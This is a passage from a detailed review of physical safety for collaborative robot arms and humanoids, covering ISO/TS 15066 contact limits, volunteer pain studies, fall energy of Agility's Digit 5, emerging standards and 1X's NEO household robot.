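DGUV explains that its research institute drew the force limits from 180 published sources and chose values below the threshold for even the lowest grade of injury on a standard medical scale. The 140 N in the chest calculation therefore comes from those sources, not from the Mainz volunteers.

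The Mainz team did not test impacts on people either. To cover impacts, DGUV and ISO doubled both kinds of limit, based on older studies in which people tolerated at least twice as much from a brief contact as from a sustained one. ISO/TS 15066 counts a contact as brief if it lasts less than half a second. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face.

### What happened when researchers hit volunteers

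In *Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), Behrens and Pliske tested the doubling on people. At the Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, they swung a pendulum weighing roughly 6 or 16 kg at volunteers and raised the speed in small steps until each person said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they could not brace themselves. The table compares the 2016 force limits for impacts with the limits Behrens and Pliske propose for blunt contact, which are again the third quartile of the results.

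| Body part | 2016 limit for an impact (N) | Fraunhofer value (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 130 |
| Face (chewing muscle) | 65 | 70 |
| Chest | 280 | 110–120 |
| Abdomen | 220 | 80 |
| Back of the hand | 280 | 250–320 |
| Shin | 260 | 270 |

The old values hold up well for the head, the hand and the shin. For the chest and abdomen, they are more than twice the force at which most volunteers felt pain. These two results come from one group of 20 people, so the exact figures could shift, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance.

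A 280 N blow to the chest doesn't necessarily injure anyone. The volunteers stopped at the first slight pain, and DGUV chose the original forces to prevent injury. But in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any contact beyond the onset of pain, which would make the chest limit too high.

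Putting 110 N into the speed formula would cut the bench arm's speed limit from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s. That figure would still be unreliable, because the stiffness of 25 N/mm is also an old value that nobody had verified by experiment. Fraunhofer IFF warns that testing robots against new force limits with the old stiffness values would give incorrect results and could endanger workers.

Behrens and Pliske also repeated part of the Mainz study, with the same type of machine and about ten people. The forces at which people felt pain were similar to those in Mainz, but the pressures were much lower at most points. For the abdomen, they propose 40 N/cm² instead of 140. Since the forces roughly agree, the two teams may have calculated peak pressure differently. Behrens and Pliske doubt the Mainz pressures and recommend their own for future standards, citing similar results from South Korea. A control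 group of ten is weak evidence for replacing a study of 100, but the disagreement is large enough that it should be resolved.

In the later paper, which covers 112 volunteers, men and women had different pain thresholds in some body regions. A limit based on a mixed group therefore depends partly on how many of each took part.

### Where the speed model is too cautious, and where it isn't cautious enough

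Engineers often complain that the speed limit is too low. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call it severely conservative. One of their reasons is that the specification assumes a collision with no rebound, in which the body absorbs all the lost energy. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption doesn't change the formula, because the force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any rebound.

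The complaint about the robot's mass is better founded, because the rule for estimating it, half the moving mass plus the load, is rough. The mass a person feels depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the blow, since an outstretched arm is much harder to push back along its length than sideways. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits using both the rule and the mass for each pose for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no tool or load. For a free impact on the abdomen, the average limit was about 1.7 m/s with the mass calculated for each pose, and 57% of that with the rule. In some poses, however, the true mass is higher than the rule gives, so the permitted speed is too high.

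Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as a lighter arm would, which would permit higher speeds under the same formula. They tested it in simulation. Whether it would protect a real hand depends on how much the controller can do in the few milliseconds before the force peaks.

The robot loses much more speed if it has no sensors that can tell a face from an abdomen, because the integrator then has to assume that it may hit the face and that the person may be trapped. For the Panda, that lowers the limit to 0.10 m/s, about 6% of the average for a free impact on the abdomen. Zanella and colleagues think reliable sensing could let such robots move more than ten times faster, but say that most industrial installations don't have it, partly because the technology is immature and partly because small firms prefer something simpler and cheaper.

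Trapping is where the model isn't cautious enough. If the arm pins a hand against the bench, the hand can't move away, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy object and μ becomes the full mass of the robot. ISO/TS 15066 halves the permitted force for a trapped body part but doesn't change the masses in the formula. For the 12 kg arm at the bench, the speed limits in metres per second work out as follows:

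| Body part | Free to move | Trapped, with the specification's masses | Trapped, unable to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Lower arm | 1.22 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Hand | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Face | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The correction hardly matters for the chest, which is already heavy. For the hand, the specification's masses give a speed more than four times too high. This is a problem because DGUV finds that trapped hands and forearms usually determine how an integrator has to design the application.

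Some researchers already treat the hand as, in effect, immovable. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives speed limits for contact with a hand of 0.26 m/s for Universal Robots' UR10e and 0.32 m/s for KUKA's iiwa, using the 280 N impact limit. These speeds match the formula for a hand that cannot move. With the specification's hand mass of 0.6 kg, both arms could travel at about 1.35 m/s.

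The usual measurement of contact forces also corrects much of the error. DGUV tells integrators to fix the measuring device in place, even when they test for a collision in open space. Because the device can't recoil when the arm hits it, the measurement is stricter than the formula, and integrators who only do the calculation don't get this protection.

Zanella and colleagues also argue that doubling the contact area permits twice the speed because it spreads the pressure, but this holds only until the force limit is reached. Behrens and Pliske describe a curve in which the permitted force rises with the contact area and then levels off at that limit. A thick pad can stop an arm from cutting into the skin, but the force still reaches the deeper tissue.

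The review's speed figures are calculations for a single arm with the flange pointing downwards, and the team did not measure any collisions. The figures show how much each assumption matters, but not how often people are trapped at work or how many arms in use run at the wrong speed.

### Children, frail people and faces

None of the volunteers was a child. The Mainz participants were at least 18, and Fraunhofer accepted only people of working age, which in Germany starts at 16. The model also uses adult body masses, such as 75 kg for the legs of a standing person. A child's lighter body and softer bones may respond quite differently, but these studies can't be used to estimate the difference.

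A person's height also affects which part of the body the gripper might hit. At the bench, the integrator might expect it to hit an adult's hands, for which the free-impact limit is 1.35 m/s. If a child stood there, the gripper might be level with the face, where the limit is 0.13 m/s. ISO excludes non-industrial robots from the specification but suggests that its principles can be useful elsewhere. Anyone using the limits around children would need a new justification for them.

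The studies also left out people who were ill, and Muttray and colleagues warn that their results cannot readily be applied to such people. But factories employ people with health problems, and DGUV wants the operating instructions to prompt employers to consider the operator's state of health.

The Mainz researchers did not test the eyes or larynx because of the medical risk. They skipped the feet because workers wear safety shoes, which is true in a factory but not everywhere. At Fraunhofer, the physicians ruled out any test on the neck muscle, since a blow there could affect nerves that control vital functions. The 2016 table still permits an impact of 300 N on the neck. Behrens and Pliske suggest 80 N, a value they had to estimate from the chewing muscle.

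DGUV wants the layout to prevent contact with the head even when people misuse the machine in foreseeable ways. If the integrator can't ensure that, such contacts must be as rare as possible and must be measured. Contact with the eyes or larynx is never allowed. *Installation and commissioning*, part of ABB's manual for its CRB 15000 arm, likewise advises designing the application so that the head and neck are never exposed to hazards.

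At the bench, this might mean limiting how high the gripper can go, keeping fast movements low and turning the sharp side of the housing away from the worker. It also means checking how people behave, because a worker who leans over to see why a screw has jammed puts their face where the integrator expected only hands.

### Sharp tools and hot loads

A sharp edge reaches the pressure limit long before the force limit. For sustained contact with the breastbone, the limits are 120 N/cm² and 140 N. If the pressure is even, the arm can press with the full 140 N only if the contact covers at least 1.2 cm². An edge with a contact area of 0.1 cm² reaches the pressure limit at 12 N, about the weight of a bag of flour.

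According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on the surface of a collaborative robot. They cite earlier work that classes a shape with an effective contact area of 0.5 cm² as sharp. The arm's maker can round off its casing, but the buyer chooses the tool and the workpiece. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* cites the example of a force-limited robot handling a knife, where the robot still needs proper guarding. DGUV also advises against large, angular or heavy workpieces, since a heavy workpiece's inertia usually pushes the contact over the limits.

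The tables cover only force and pressure, not heat, so an arm handling a hot part could pass every contact test and still burn someone on contact. The integrator has to address heat as a separate hazard in the risk assessment, for instance by letting the part cool first or by shielding it. If the part can't be made safe to touch, the application may need a fence.

### Why only an application can be collaborative

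Sellers often call this kind of arm a collaborative robot, or cobot. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 uses "collaborative" only to describe applications. Zanella and colleagues explain that an integrator can design, verify and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot on its own. They see a real risk that buyers will believe a cobot is safe by design and neglect other protection.

The calculations support the change in wording because they show that the arm at the bench has no single safe speed. Its limit could be 0.58 m/s or 0.07 m/s, depending on whether it might bump a chest or trap a face. The arm's data sheet doesn't include the type of contact or the other conditions that affect safety. A heavier housing changes the mass, a sharper one changes the pressure, and a shelf behind the worker could turn a harmless bump into a crushing injury.

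According to Zanella and colleagues, writing in January 2026, Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025 contains the contact limits and calculation methods of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged. This made the limits part of a full standard without adopting Fraunhofer's lower values for the chest and abdomen. Zanella and colleagues expect a future revision of ISO/TS 15066 to keep the same document number. In 2016, ISO said it expected the force and pressure values to change in later editions.

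### The site review without a fence

Under DGUV's guidance, written for the 2016 text, an integrator still has a lot of work to do when there is no fence. The integrator first works out how the arm could touch someone. For example, a worker might reach in by reflex, lean over to watch, grab a falling part or get bumped by the tool. For each situation that matters, the integrator measures force and pressure with a device that has a spring in place of soft tissue. If the readings are too high, the integrator lowers the speed or the force setting. If the pressure is still too high, the tool needs padding or a different shape.

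DGUV found that changing the spring in the measuring device made little difference to the force, so a single hard spring might be enough for most of the body. But a later guideline from its research institute, IFA, requires users to convert the readings with a table, because the springs in these devices don't always match the stiffness of the body.

Other checks cover whether the room is lit well enough to see where contact could happen, whether the floor is slippery, whether a third person can wander into the shared space, and whether a trapped worker can get free, for example by releasing the arm's brakes. The integrator must give the customer the force and pressure values for each expected contact. It must also put its own nameplate on the finished system, because the arm maker's is not sufficient.

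German law also requires the employer to assess the workplace and keep a record. DGUV recommends annual inspections and reconsidering the contact forces after a new program, a change of parts, a repair or a crash. The check after a new program is probably missed more often than the others, because a new program is easy to load and leaves no visible trace at the bench.

The arm at the bench needs nearly all the same checks as the warehouse cell. The main difference is that the integrator measures contact forces instead of working out where to put a light curtain. If the integrator skips those measurements, the arm runs just as well, and someone walking past won't notice the omission as they would a missing light curtain.

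It is unclear how many buyers do this work. DGUV's guidance draws on insurers' experience and accident reports, but gives no figure for how many firms comply. Zanella and colleagues describe fixed, cautious speed limits as common in practice, but don't support this with a survey. They also note that ambiguities in the standards can lead to inconsistent assessments. The most useful evidence would be a random sample of working installations, in which inspectors compared the date of the last force measurement with the date of the last program change.

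## Agility's Digit: a walking robot leaves its enclosure

If someone cuts the power to a robot arm on a workbench, its brakes hold it still, but a robot standing on two legs may fall over. Digit, made by Agility Robotics of Salem, Oregon, is one of the few two-legged robots that do paid work, mostly moving containers around warehouses and factories. Earlier models worked behind barriers. On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it intends to run without them.

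### Behind the plexiglass

At a factory of the car-parts maker Schaeffler, an earlier Digit lifted 11 kg baskets at a stamping press and carried them to a conveyor belt, a trip of about a minute. The robot could not detect people, so a plexiglass barrier kept them away. Agility's other customers include the warehouse operator GXO and Toyota's manufacturing company in Canada. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports a total of nine customer facilities and more than 65,000 hours of operation.

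Those hours are decent evidence that a walking robot can do a dull job for a long time. They are much weaker evidence of safety near people, because the barriers kept people away. The total is also small by the measure safety engineers use, since performance level d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours. Even 65,000 hours without such a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is no worse than about one in 22,000 hours. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day would need about 1,000 days without a dangerous failure to demonstrate level d by experience alone.

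In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes barriers around Digit that are about waist high. A barrier this high stops people from wandering in, but a person can reach over it, and a robot about 1.75 m tall could fall across it. The installer therefore has to work out how far from the robot to place it, as an integrator does with a light curtain. An enclosed Digit probably gets a site review similar to the one for the arm that stacks pallets.

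Agility's argument for removing the barriers is mainly about fleet size. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs a "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If he meant feet, the enclosures would cover 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 m²), which would fit in a very large warehouse. The bigger problem is probably that a walled-in robot can't walk to wherever the work is. If it never has to walk, a bolted-down arm might do the same job for less money.

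### What Digit 5 does near people

Digit 5 uses cameras, other sensors and AI software to look for people, and it stops or sits down if someone comes too close. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. A Chinese launch report, 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), adds that a separate safety controller inside the robot triggers a graded response when a person enters the danger range. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5 dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling reduces the distance the robot could fall.

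Agility calls this approach cooperative safety. Its chief product officer, Melonee Wise, distinguished it from collaborative safety at a trade show in 2025 (Tech Briefs, 2025). In her usage, a collaborative robot and a person can touch the same object at the same time, while a cooperative robot can be in the same place as a person but does not touch the same things. Cooperative safety is close to what ISO/TS 15066 calls speed and separation monitoring, so the contact limits matter only if that safeguard fails.

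Wise also said that no humanoids were cooperatively safe, including her own company's. Wheeled warehouse robots already keep their distance from people by avoiding contact with everything. A humanoid can't do this because it has to pick things up, so its software has to tell a person from a tote. Agility's chief executive gives the similar example of telling a person from a stone pillar.

A light curtain reacts to anything that blocks it, whereas a detection program can miss someone crouching behind a trolley even when every component is working. A performance level based on component failures doesn't capture that kind of error. Agility Robotics is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the use of AI in safety functions. The company's *Built for the Real World* also proposes measuring how often Agility's models fail, identifying the causes and continuing to monitor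 the robots after delivery. Monitoring should catch a model that gets worse over time, but only after people have been working near it.

The safety response can also create a hazard. Agility's chief executive talks about powering off parts of the robot when a person approaches. Digit 5 can carry 22.7 kg and work at heights of up to 2.2 m. An arm that loses power while holding a full tote might drop it, so the right response depends on what the robot is carrying and whether anyone is underneath. Wise listed seven problems that manufacturers have to solve before humanoids can leave their enclosures, including payload control, human detection and the choice of safety response.

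### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

A robot with actively controlled stability needs continuous power and control to stay balanced. When it stands still, its centre of mass must stay above the area covered by its feet. When it walks, it repeatedly tips out of that position and puts a foot down in time to catch itself. Motors in its legs make small corrections throughout.

If Digit loses power, it can no longer make the corrections that keep it upright. A rigid pole 1.75 m long, leaning 5° from the vertical, would take only about a second to tip far enough for its top to hit a nearby person in the chest. Digit wouldn't fall exactly like a pole, because its knees would probably fold, but bystanders would have little more time to get out of the way.

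This conflicts with the simplest kind of emergency stop, a category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts the power. For a fixed arm, a category 0 stop usually ends the danger. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans warns that the same stop on a walking humanoid can cause a fall more dangerous than the hazard that prompted it. Bivans is chief technology officer of FORT Robotics, which sells safety systems and is now a partner of Agility, but the risk he describes follows from physics.

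Up to the third generation of Digit, the robot's only functional safety feature was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but found that the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller. Later Digits got an onboard safety controller, a hand-held control for the customer's staff and a category 1 stop. The category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility still judged these measures insufficient to protect people nearby, and kept every Digit in the field behind barriers.

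A category 1 stop only partly solves the problem, because it needs a charged battery and working motors, sensors and software, and a fault in one of them may have caused the stop. An arm can rely on its brakes if that happens, but a robot on two legs still has to keep its balance. Balancing therefore becomes a safety function, and somebody has to establish how reliable it is.

### The energy of a fall

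An earlier Digit weighed about 65 kg. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases

E = m × g × h = 65 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 510 J

The chest limit in ISO/TS 15066 corresponds to about 1.6 J of energy absorbed on contact, and the fall releases more than 300 times that. The ratio overstates the danger because only part of the fall's energy would reach a person.

For a rough estimate, the robot can again be modeled as a rigid, uniform pole 1.75 m long that pivots at its feet. Suppose its top hits someone standing 1.2 m away in the chest, 1.3 m above the floor.

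1. At the moment of contact, the centre of mass has dropped only 0.225 m, so the robot has released about 143 J of the 510 J.
2. A pole that strikes with its end behaves like an object of a third of its mass, here about 22 kg. If the chest counts as 40 kg, as in the contact model, about 65% of the energy goes into compressing the body. That is 93 J. The rest remains as movement of the robot and the person together.
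3. Folding knees and friction in the gears would absorb some of the energy. The robot might also strike a glancing blow, or miss.

The 93 J is still about 60 times the energy at the chest limit. That ratio doesn't measure how badly the person would be hurt, because the contact model's spring isn't meant for such deep compression and ISO set the limit well below serious injury. But folding and friction would have to absorb nearly all the energy to bring the blow within the limit.

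A crouching person is worse off, because the robot has released about 300 J by the time the top of the pole lands on their back, say 0.8 m above the floor, and the floor stops them from moving away. People crouch to pick up dropped boxes and clear jams, and small maintenance jobs like these already account for many deaths around conventional robots.

Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, about twice as much as the robot in this example. The same 0.8 m drop would release about 1,010 J, or 1,190 J with a full load.

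The robot's height also affects how far away people need to be. Suppose a robot walks at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and needs another 0.8 s to stop in balance. In that second, a person walking towards it covers 1.6 m and the robot covers 0.6 m, so the robot has to detect the person at least 2.2 m away, before any allowance for sensor error. If the robot might topple as it stops, adding its height of about 1.8 m raises the distance to 4 m. These timings are invented, and Digit 5 may well stop faster. Kneeling would shorten the reach of a fall, but only once the robot had finished kneeling.

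### Outside assessment so far

Neither Agility's account of its safety work nor the launch reports mention an independent certificate for Digit 5. Le Fil Robotique's *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes* (2026) describes the CE mark for European sales as a target.

Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that the earlier Digit passed a field evaluation by a nationally recognised testing laboratory, a private body that OSHA accepts as competent. Such evaluations take place at a customer's premises, in this case an online retailer's fulfilment centre, and cover mechanical hazards, electric shock and interaction with people. Agility also calls Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", which overstates the result, because OSHA recognises the laboratory but does not approve robots. The company notes that these evaluations are specific to one site, so a pass doesn't carry over to another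 warehouse, let alone to a new model that weighs twice as much and has no barrier.

NVIDIA, which makes the computer that will run Digit 5's human detection, has its own inspection laboratory for robotic AI systems. Controls, Drives & Automation reports that a US accreditation board has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality. The board's finding applies to the laboratory, not to Digit. If the laboratory inspected Digit 5, it would be assessing a robot that relies on NVIDIA hardware.

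Much of the remaining evidence is supposed to come from customers. In August 2026, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reported a plan to send the first units out in December and deploy more after gathering safety data. The launch reports in September gave later dates, with early access in the first half of 2027 and general sales at the end of that year. Le Fil Robotique also reports that Agility will use the first deployments to validate the robot's safety in real conditions. This is sensible if the barriers stay up while the data come in, but removing them earlier would leave the customer's employees working around a robot whose safety is still being tested.

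Agility has also demonstrated the robot's balance by suddenly removing the floor beneath it. The robot took a corrective step and kept hold of its load. This demonstration covers one kind of disturbance, but a warehouse has others, such as a loose strap, a wet patch or a collision with a pallet truck.

### The site work that remains

Sellers present Digit as a robot for unmodified buildings. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes it as working in human-built environments without costly modification, and 凤凰网 reports that Digit 5 fits existing shelves, aisles and workstations. This is partly true, since nobody has to fence off an area and the robot's proportions suit shelves that people already use.

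Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst lists aisle widths, where chargers are placed and how traffic is organised among the practical constraints that shaped Digit 5. Someone still has to deal with these in each building. Customers can also connect the robots to conveyors and other mobile robots, and fit different grippers. Each of these changes affects what could hit or trap a person.

Some safety equipment may also have to be installed. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that provides a hand-held stop device and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors collect. Bivans, writing about humanoids in general, wants a site-wide controller that grants a robot access to an area depending on how many people are there. If a fleet depends on sensors and radio links around the building,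 the space is no longer unmodified. That may improve safety, since somebody would have to survey the building to decide where the sensors go.

The robot can't check for itself whether the corner in Tangermann's description is safe, because its sensors can't detect a person through a wall. If people come into view only 2 m away, a robot that needs 4 m will react too late, however well its software works. An integrator who relies on the data sheet may never learn about the corner, but one who walks the route can fit a mirror, slow the robot down before the corner or send it another way.

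The floor needs a similar inspection. Unlike a fixed arm, which needs a foundation that can carry it, a walking robot needs good footing along its whole route. Spilled oil or plastic wrap left on the ground can change the result, so the employer needs to repeat part of the inspection every day after handover.

### ISO 25785-1 and the part that comes later

ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of a mobile robot's travel, so ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. It will apply to legged robots, wheeled robots that balance, and any arms they carry.

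The scope is limited to workplaces where the public has no access or only restricted access. A Digit in a warehouse would come under it, but the same robot serving customers in a shop would not. For such places, ISO refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots. The draft also leaves out:

- robots whose speed and direction of travel are entirely under a person's control, for example by remote control;
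- robots that people ride or wear;
- floor-cleaning robots;
- hazards from freezers, explosive atmospheres and dangerous loads such as molten metal.

In June 2026 the document was a committee draft, open to comment from the national bodies on the committee. It still had to go through a wider enquiry and a vote before publication, so its requirements could change.

ISO 25785-1 deals with the robot and is mainly for manufacturers. ISO plans to develop a separate Part 2 on integrating these robots into applications. A reader would expect Part 2 to contain the requirements about blind corners, floors, neighbouring machines and people's routes through a building, so the part closest to a site review will come after Part 1.

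ISO followed the same order with industrial arms, and the part on integration came five years after the first. The gap could be shorter this time, especially since the committee can borrow from ISO 10218-2. But if Agility keeps to its timetable, customers will probably install Digit 5 before Part 2 exists.

Integrators will have some guidance. Agility lists ISO 12100 and R15.08, the US standard for industrial mobile robots, among the standards it works with. It is also helping to prepare a US technical report on robots that balance. But these documents do not yet contain agreed requirements for a site where a 129 kg robot may fall over.

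Manufacturers have a large role in writing the new standard. According to Tech Briefs, the US delegation's leaders included Kevin Reese of Agility, who was the project leader, and Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, which also makes legged robots. This is normal in standards work, and few other people have watched such robots run for thousands of hours. It also gives companies that want to sell humanoids a say in what counts as safe enough. Votes by national bodies limit that influence, although many of their experts come from industry too.

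### The IEEE study group's report

A group convened by the engineering association IEEE spent 18 months looking for gaps in the existing standards. Its report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, with 14 co-authors, 2025), concludes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still, and that extending the current requirements would not be enough for humanoids.

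The group identified stability as the critical bottleneck. Its market survey covered more than 160 models from over 120 companies. The models weighed 66 kg on average, and nearly all had a hard shell of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. The group warns that a robot that fails completely may trap anyone or anything underneath, including pets, toddlers and elderly people. It therefore wants an accepted safety standard in place before humanoids work around the public or untrained people.

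Its second concern is classification, because a humanoid's appearance reveals little about its risks. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* proposes classifying the robots by their physical capabilities, behaviour, place of use and exposure to risk. The same robot would then need different evidence for a warehouse than for a care home. Similar reasoning lies behind ISO 10218's move from certifying robots as collaborative to assessing applications.

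The third concern is how people respond to a robot shaped like a person. The group expects a lifelike form to make people trust a robot too much and overestimate what it understands. A worker might assume, for instance, that a robot facing them has detected them. Digit 5's lights and sounds could help if people in the building know what the signals mean, so site preparation also has to include training.

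The report divides the next steps among three organisations: ASTM would develop test methods, IEEE would define measures of performance and ISO would set safety thresholds. Prather works for ASTM, so he has a professional interest in more standards work. The report is a roadmap based on expert judgement and doesn't estimate how often humanoids fall at work or hurt anyone. But its conclusion about stability agrees with the physics and with Agility's own experience.

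### An arm maker's objection

In Universal Robots' *Beyond human imitation*, David Brandt, the arm maker's chief technology officer, goes further and argues that the promise of humanoids appears to rest on accepting a much lower level of safety than factories demand of a robot arm, which often works behind a fence. The company would benefit if buyers agreed, because its arms compete with humanoids for some jobs.

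He supports the claim with a risk assessment of a robot that weighs more than 30 kg and may fall. Three factors determine how reliable the fall-prevention function must be:

- how severe the injury could be;
- how often people are exposed, which he rates as high because they work close to the robot;
- whether they could avoid the fall, which he considers often impossible, for example when the robot is behind them.

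Brandt accepts that injuries may be minor in a controlled workplace with protective shoes, no stairs and no children. He calls for at least performance level c there, and for level e where severe injury is possible. He doubts that many humanoid makers, if any, can support their stability claims.

The difference between those levels is large for a fleet. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day would run for a total of about 1.1 million hours a year. Their fall-prevention functions would fail dangerously about three times a year at the minimum reliability for level c, and about once in nine years at the minimum reliability for level e. Not every failure would lead to a robot hitting somebody.

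Brandt's milder case doesn't fit Digit 5 well. An injury from a 129 kg robot is hard to treat as minor, whatever shoes people are wearing. His rating for exposure is more open to dispute. Agility wants people to stay at a safe distance, and under ISO 13849-1, rare exposure would lower the required performance level from e to d. The human-detection system would then have to be reliable enough to keep exposure rare. Neither Agility's account nor the launch reports give a performance level for that system or for the robot's balance, so an outsider can't check whether Digit 5 meets even the lower requirement.

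Humanoid makers have two replies. Bivans argues that the old safety rules suit fixed machines and that applying them literally to a balancing robot, as with the category 0 stop, makes it less safe. He also thinks that safety systems which always assume the worst case restrict robots unnecessarily. The first point is right, but the second is harder to accept without data, because a system can relax that assumption only if it reliably recognises when the worst case isn't happening.

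Agility replies that it has not lowered the level of safety. It started in controlled industrial sites, kept its robots behind barriers and is helping to write the missing standards. It is as critical as Brandt of companies whose robots bump into people in public demonstrations, and it says that shops and homes will require far stronger evidence. This is a fair answer for the earlier Digits, because an enclosure protects people from a humanoid roughly as well as a fence protects them from a robot arm.

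The answer is less certain for Digit 5, because the comparison was fair only with the barrier in place. Agility also has strong commercial reasons to remove the barrier. Bloomberg reported revenue of about $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million for 2025, ahead of a stock-market listing that values the company at $2.5 billion. Agility has about $300 million in multiyear orders, but according to 凤凰网 they depend on the robot meeting its specifications and delivery dates.

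## Humanoids in private homes: no installer and no inspection

An employer that removes the barriers around its warehouse robots still has a duty to check the building, but no employer has that duty in a private home, and nobody comes to install equipment or test it. The main example is NEO, a two-legged household robot from 1X, which was founded in 2014 and now has a factory in Hayward, California.

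### NEO in late 2026

1X opened orders for its humanoid robot, NEO, on 28 October 2025. NEO costs $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026). Buyers booked 10,000 robots in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), though a booking requires only a refundable $200 deposit. The first robots from the factory were going mainly to 1X's own staff, who test them at home. 1X promised to start delivering to customers before the end of 2026.

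It is unclear whether any customer has a NEO yet. In late October, Компьютерра (2026) said in the headline of a Russian article, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, that humanoids had finally reached people's flats. But on 3 November Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, which fits 1X's timetable better.

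NEO is 1.68 m tall and weighs 30 kg, less than a quarter of Digit 5's weight. The specifications in 1X's *NEO* describe a soft polymer body, covered joints that can't pinch a finger, and motors that pull on tendons to keep the limbs light. The specifications don't mention a safety certificate or give a performance level for any safety function.

Accounts also differ on how much NEO does by itself. Компьютерра describes a robot controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 1X says NEO is autonomous by default, with staff guiding it through unfamiliar chores in sessions the owner books. Owners can also steer it from anywhere with an app and a headset. The amount of remote operation matters for safety because the operator may be the only trained person who ever sees the home.

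### Delivery day

Suppose NEO arrives at a house where two parents live with a two-year-old, a dog and a grandmother who walks with a stick. The house has a staircase, a loose rug and a narrow kitchen. The table lists the eleven checks from the fenced cell and who is best placed to make each one here.

| Check | Who can make it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of use | 1X, in advance | Whether the family keeps to them |
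| People | The buyer | Whether 1X ever learns about the child |
| Tasks and misuse | 1X in advance, an operator for booked chores | Requests that nobody foresaw |
| Layout | Nobody, unless the buyer thinks of it | Places where NEO could trap someone |
| Surroundings | The buyer, helped by NEO's sensors | The rug, the stairs, a weak network |
| Safeguards | 1X, in advance | Whether they suit this house |
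| Stopping | 1X, in advance | How close people are when they come into view |
| Entry and restart | The buyer | Who is in the room when NEO starts |
| Validation | Nobody | Any test in these rooms |
| Handover | 1X, through its instructions | Guests, carers and babysitters |
| Change | 1X for software, the buyer for the house | Whether anyone repeats the earlier checks |

The buyer knows more than any integrator would about who lives in the house, but may not know which facts matter for safety. For example, a parent without training may not notice that a small child's face is roughly level with the robot's hands.

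The layout check is weakened in a similar way. The gap between the fridge and the worktop is this house's equivalent of the warehouse pillar. NEO's cameras can probably show whether the gap is wide enough to walk through, but not that the grandmother likes to stand there and hold on to the counter.

1X can measure how long NEO takes to stop, but a home's doors and corners determine how far ahead it can detect someone. NEO walks at up to 1.4 m/s. If it takes 0.2 s to react and 0.8 s to stop in balance, as in the Digit example, it has to detect a person walking towards it from about 2.4 m away. Few bedroom doors allow detection at that distance. If NEO walks at 0.5 m/s and stops in 0.4 s after reacting, the distance falls to about 1.2 m. These times are invented, but they show why a slow robot suits a house better. The distances are calculated using ISO 13855, which excludes people under 14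 and people who run, and both exclusions apply to the toddler.

An operator can make up for some of this by refusing a chore or asking someone to move the rug. But operators work from the robot's cameras, with a delay. If the video and network take 0.2 s and the operator reacts in 0.5 s, a robot at full walking speed travels about a metre before it begins to stop. An emergency stop therefore has to work without the operator. 1X says NEO's onboard computer runs its safety-critical functions, so a lost connection shouldn't disable them.

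Remote control also makes it harder to restart the robot safely. Like a worker at the reset button of a fenced cell, a parent who starts NEO from the office is out of its reach, but the parent may not know that someone is kneeling behind the sofa.

The largest gap is validation, because nobody tests the robot in the house before its first chore. 1X could use the first booked session as an acceptance test. An operator would walk the robot through every room, try the stop control with the family present and mark the stairs as off limits. This would take perhaps an hour per home, which is a small addition to the sale of a $20,000 robot.

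Afterwards, both the house and the robot keep changing. The family buys a pushchair, the child learns to climb, and 1X promises that NEO will gain new abilities with use. Redwood, the learned model that controls NEO, turns camera images and instructions into movements, so an update can change what the robot does in an unchanged room. Researchers do test such models in homes new to the models, but a test done before an update doesn't cover how the robot behaves after it.

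### How a manufacturer assesses a home it never sees

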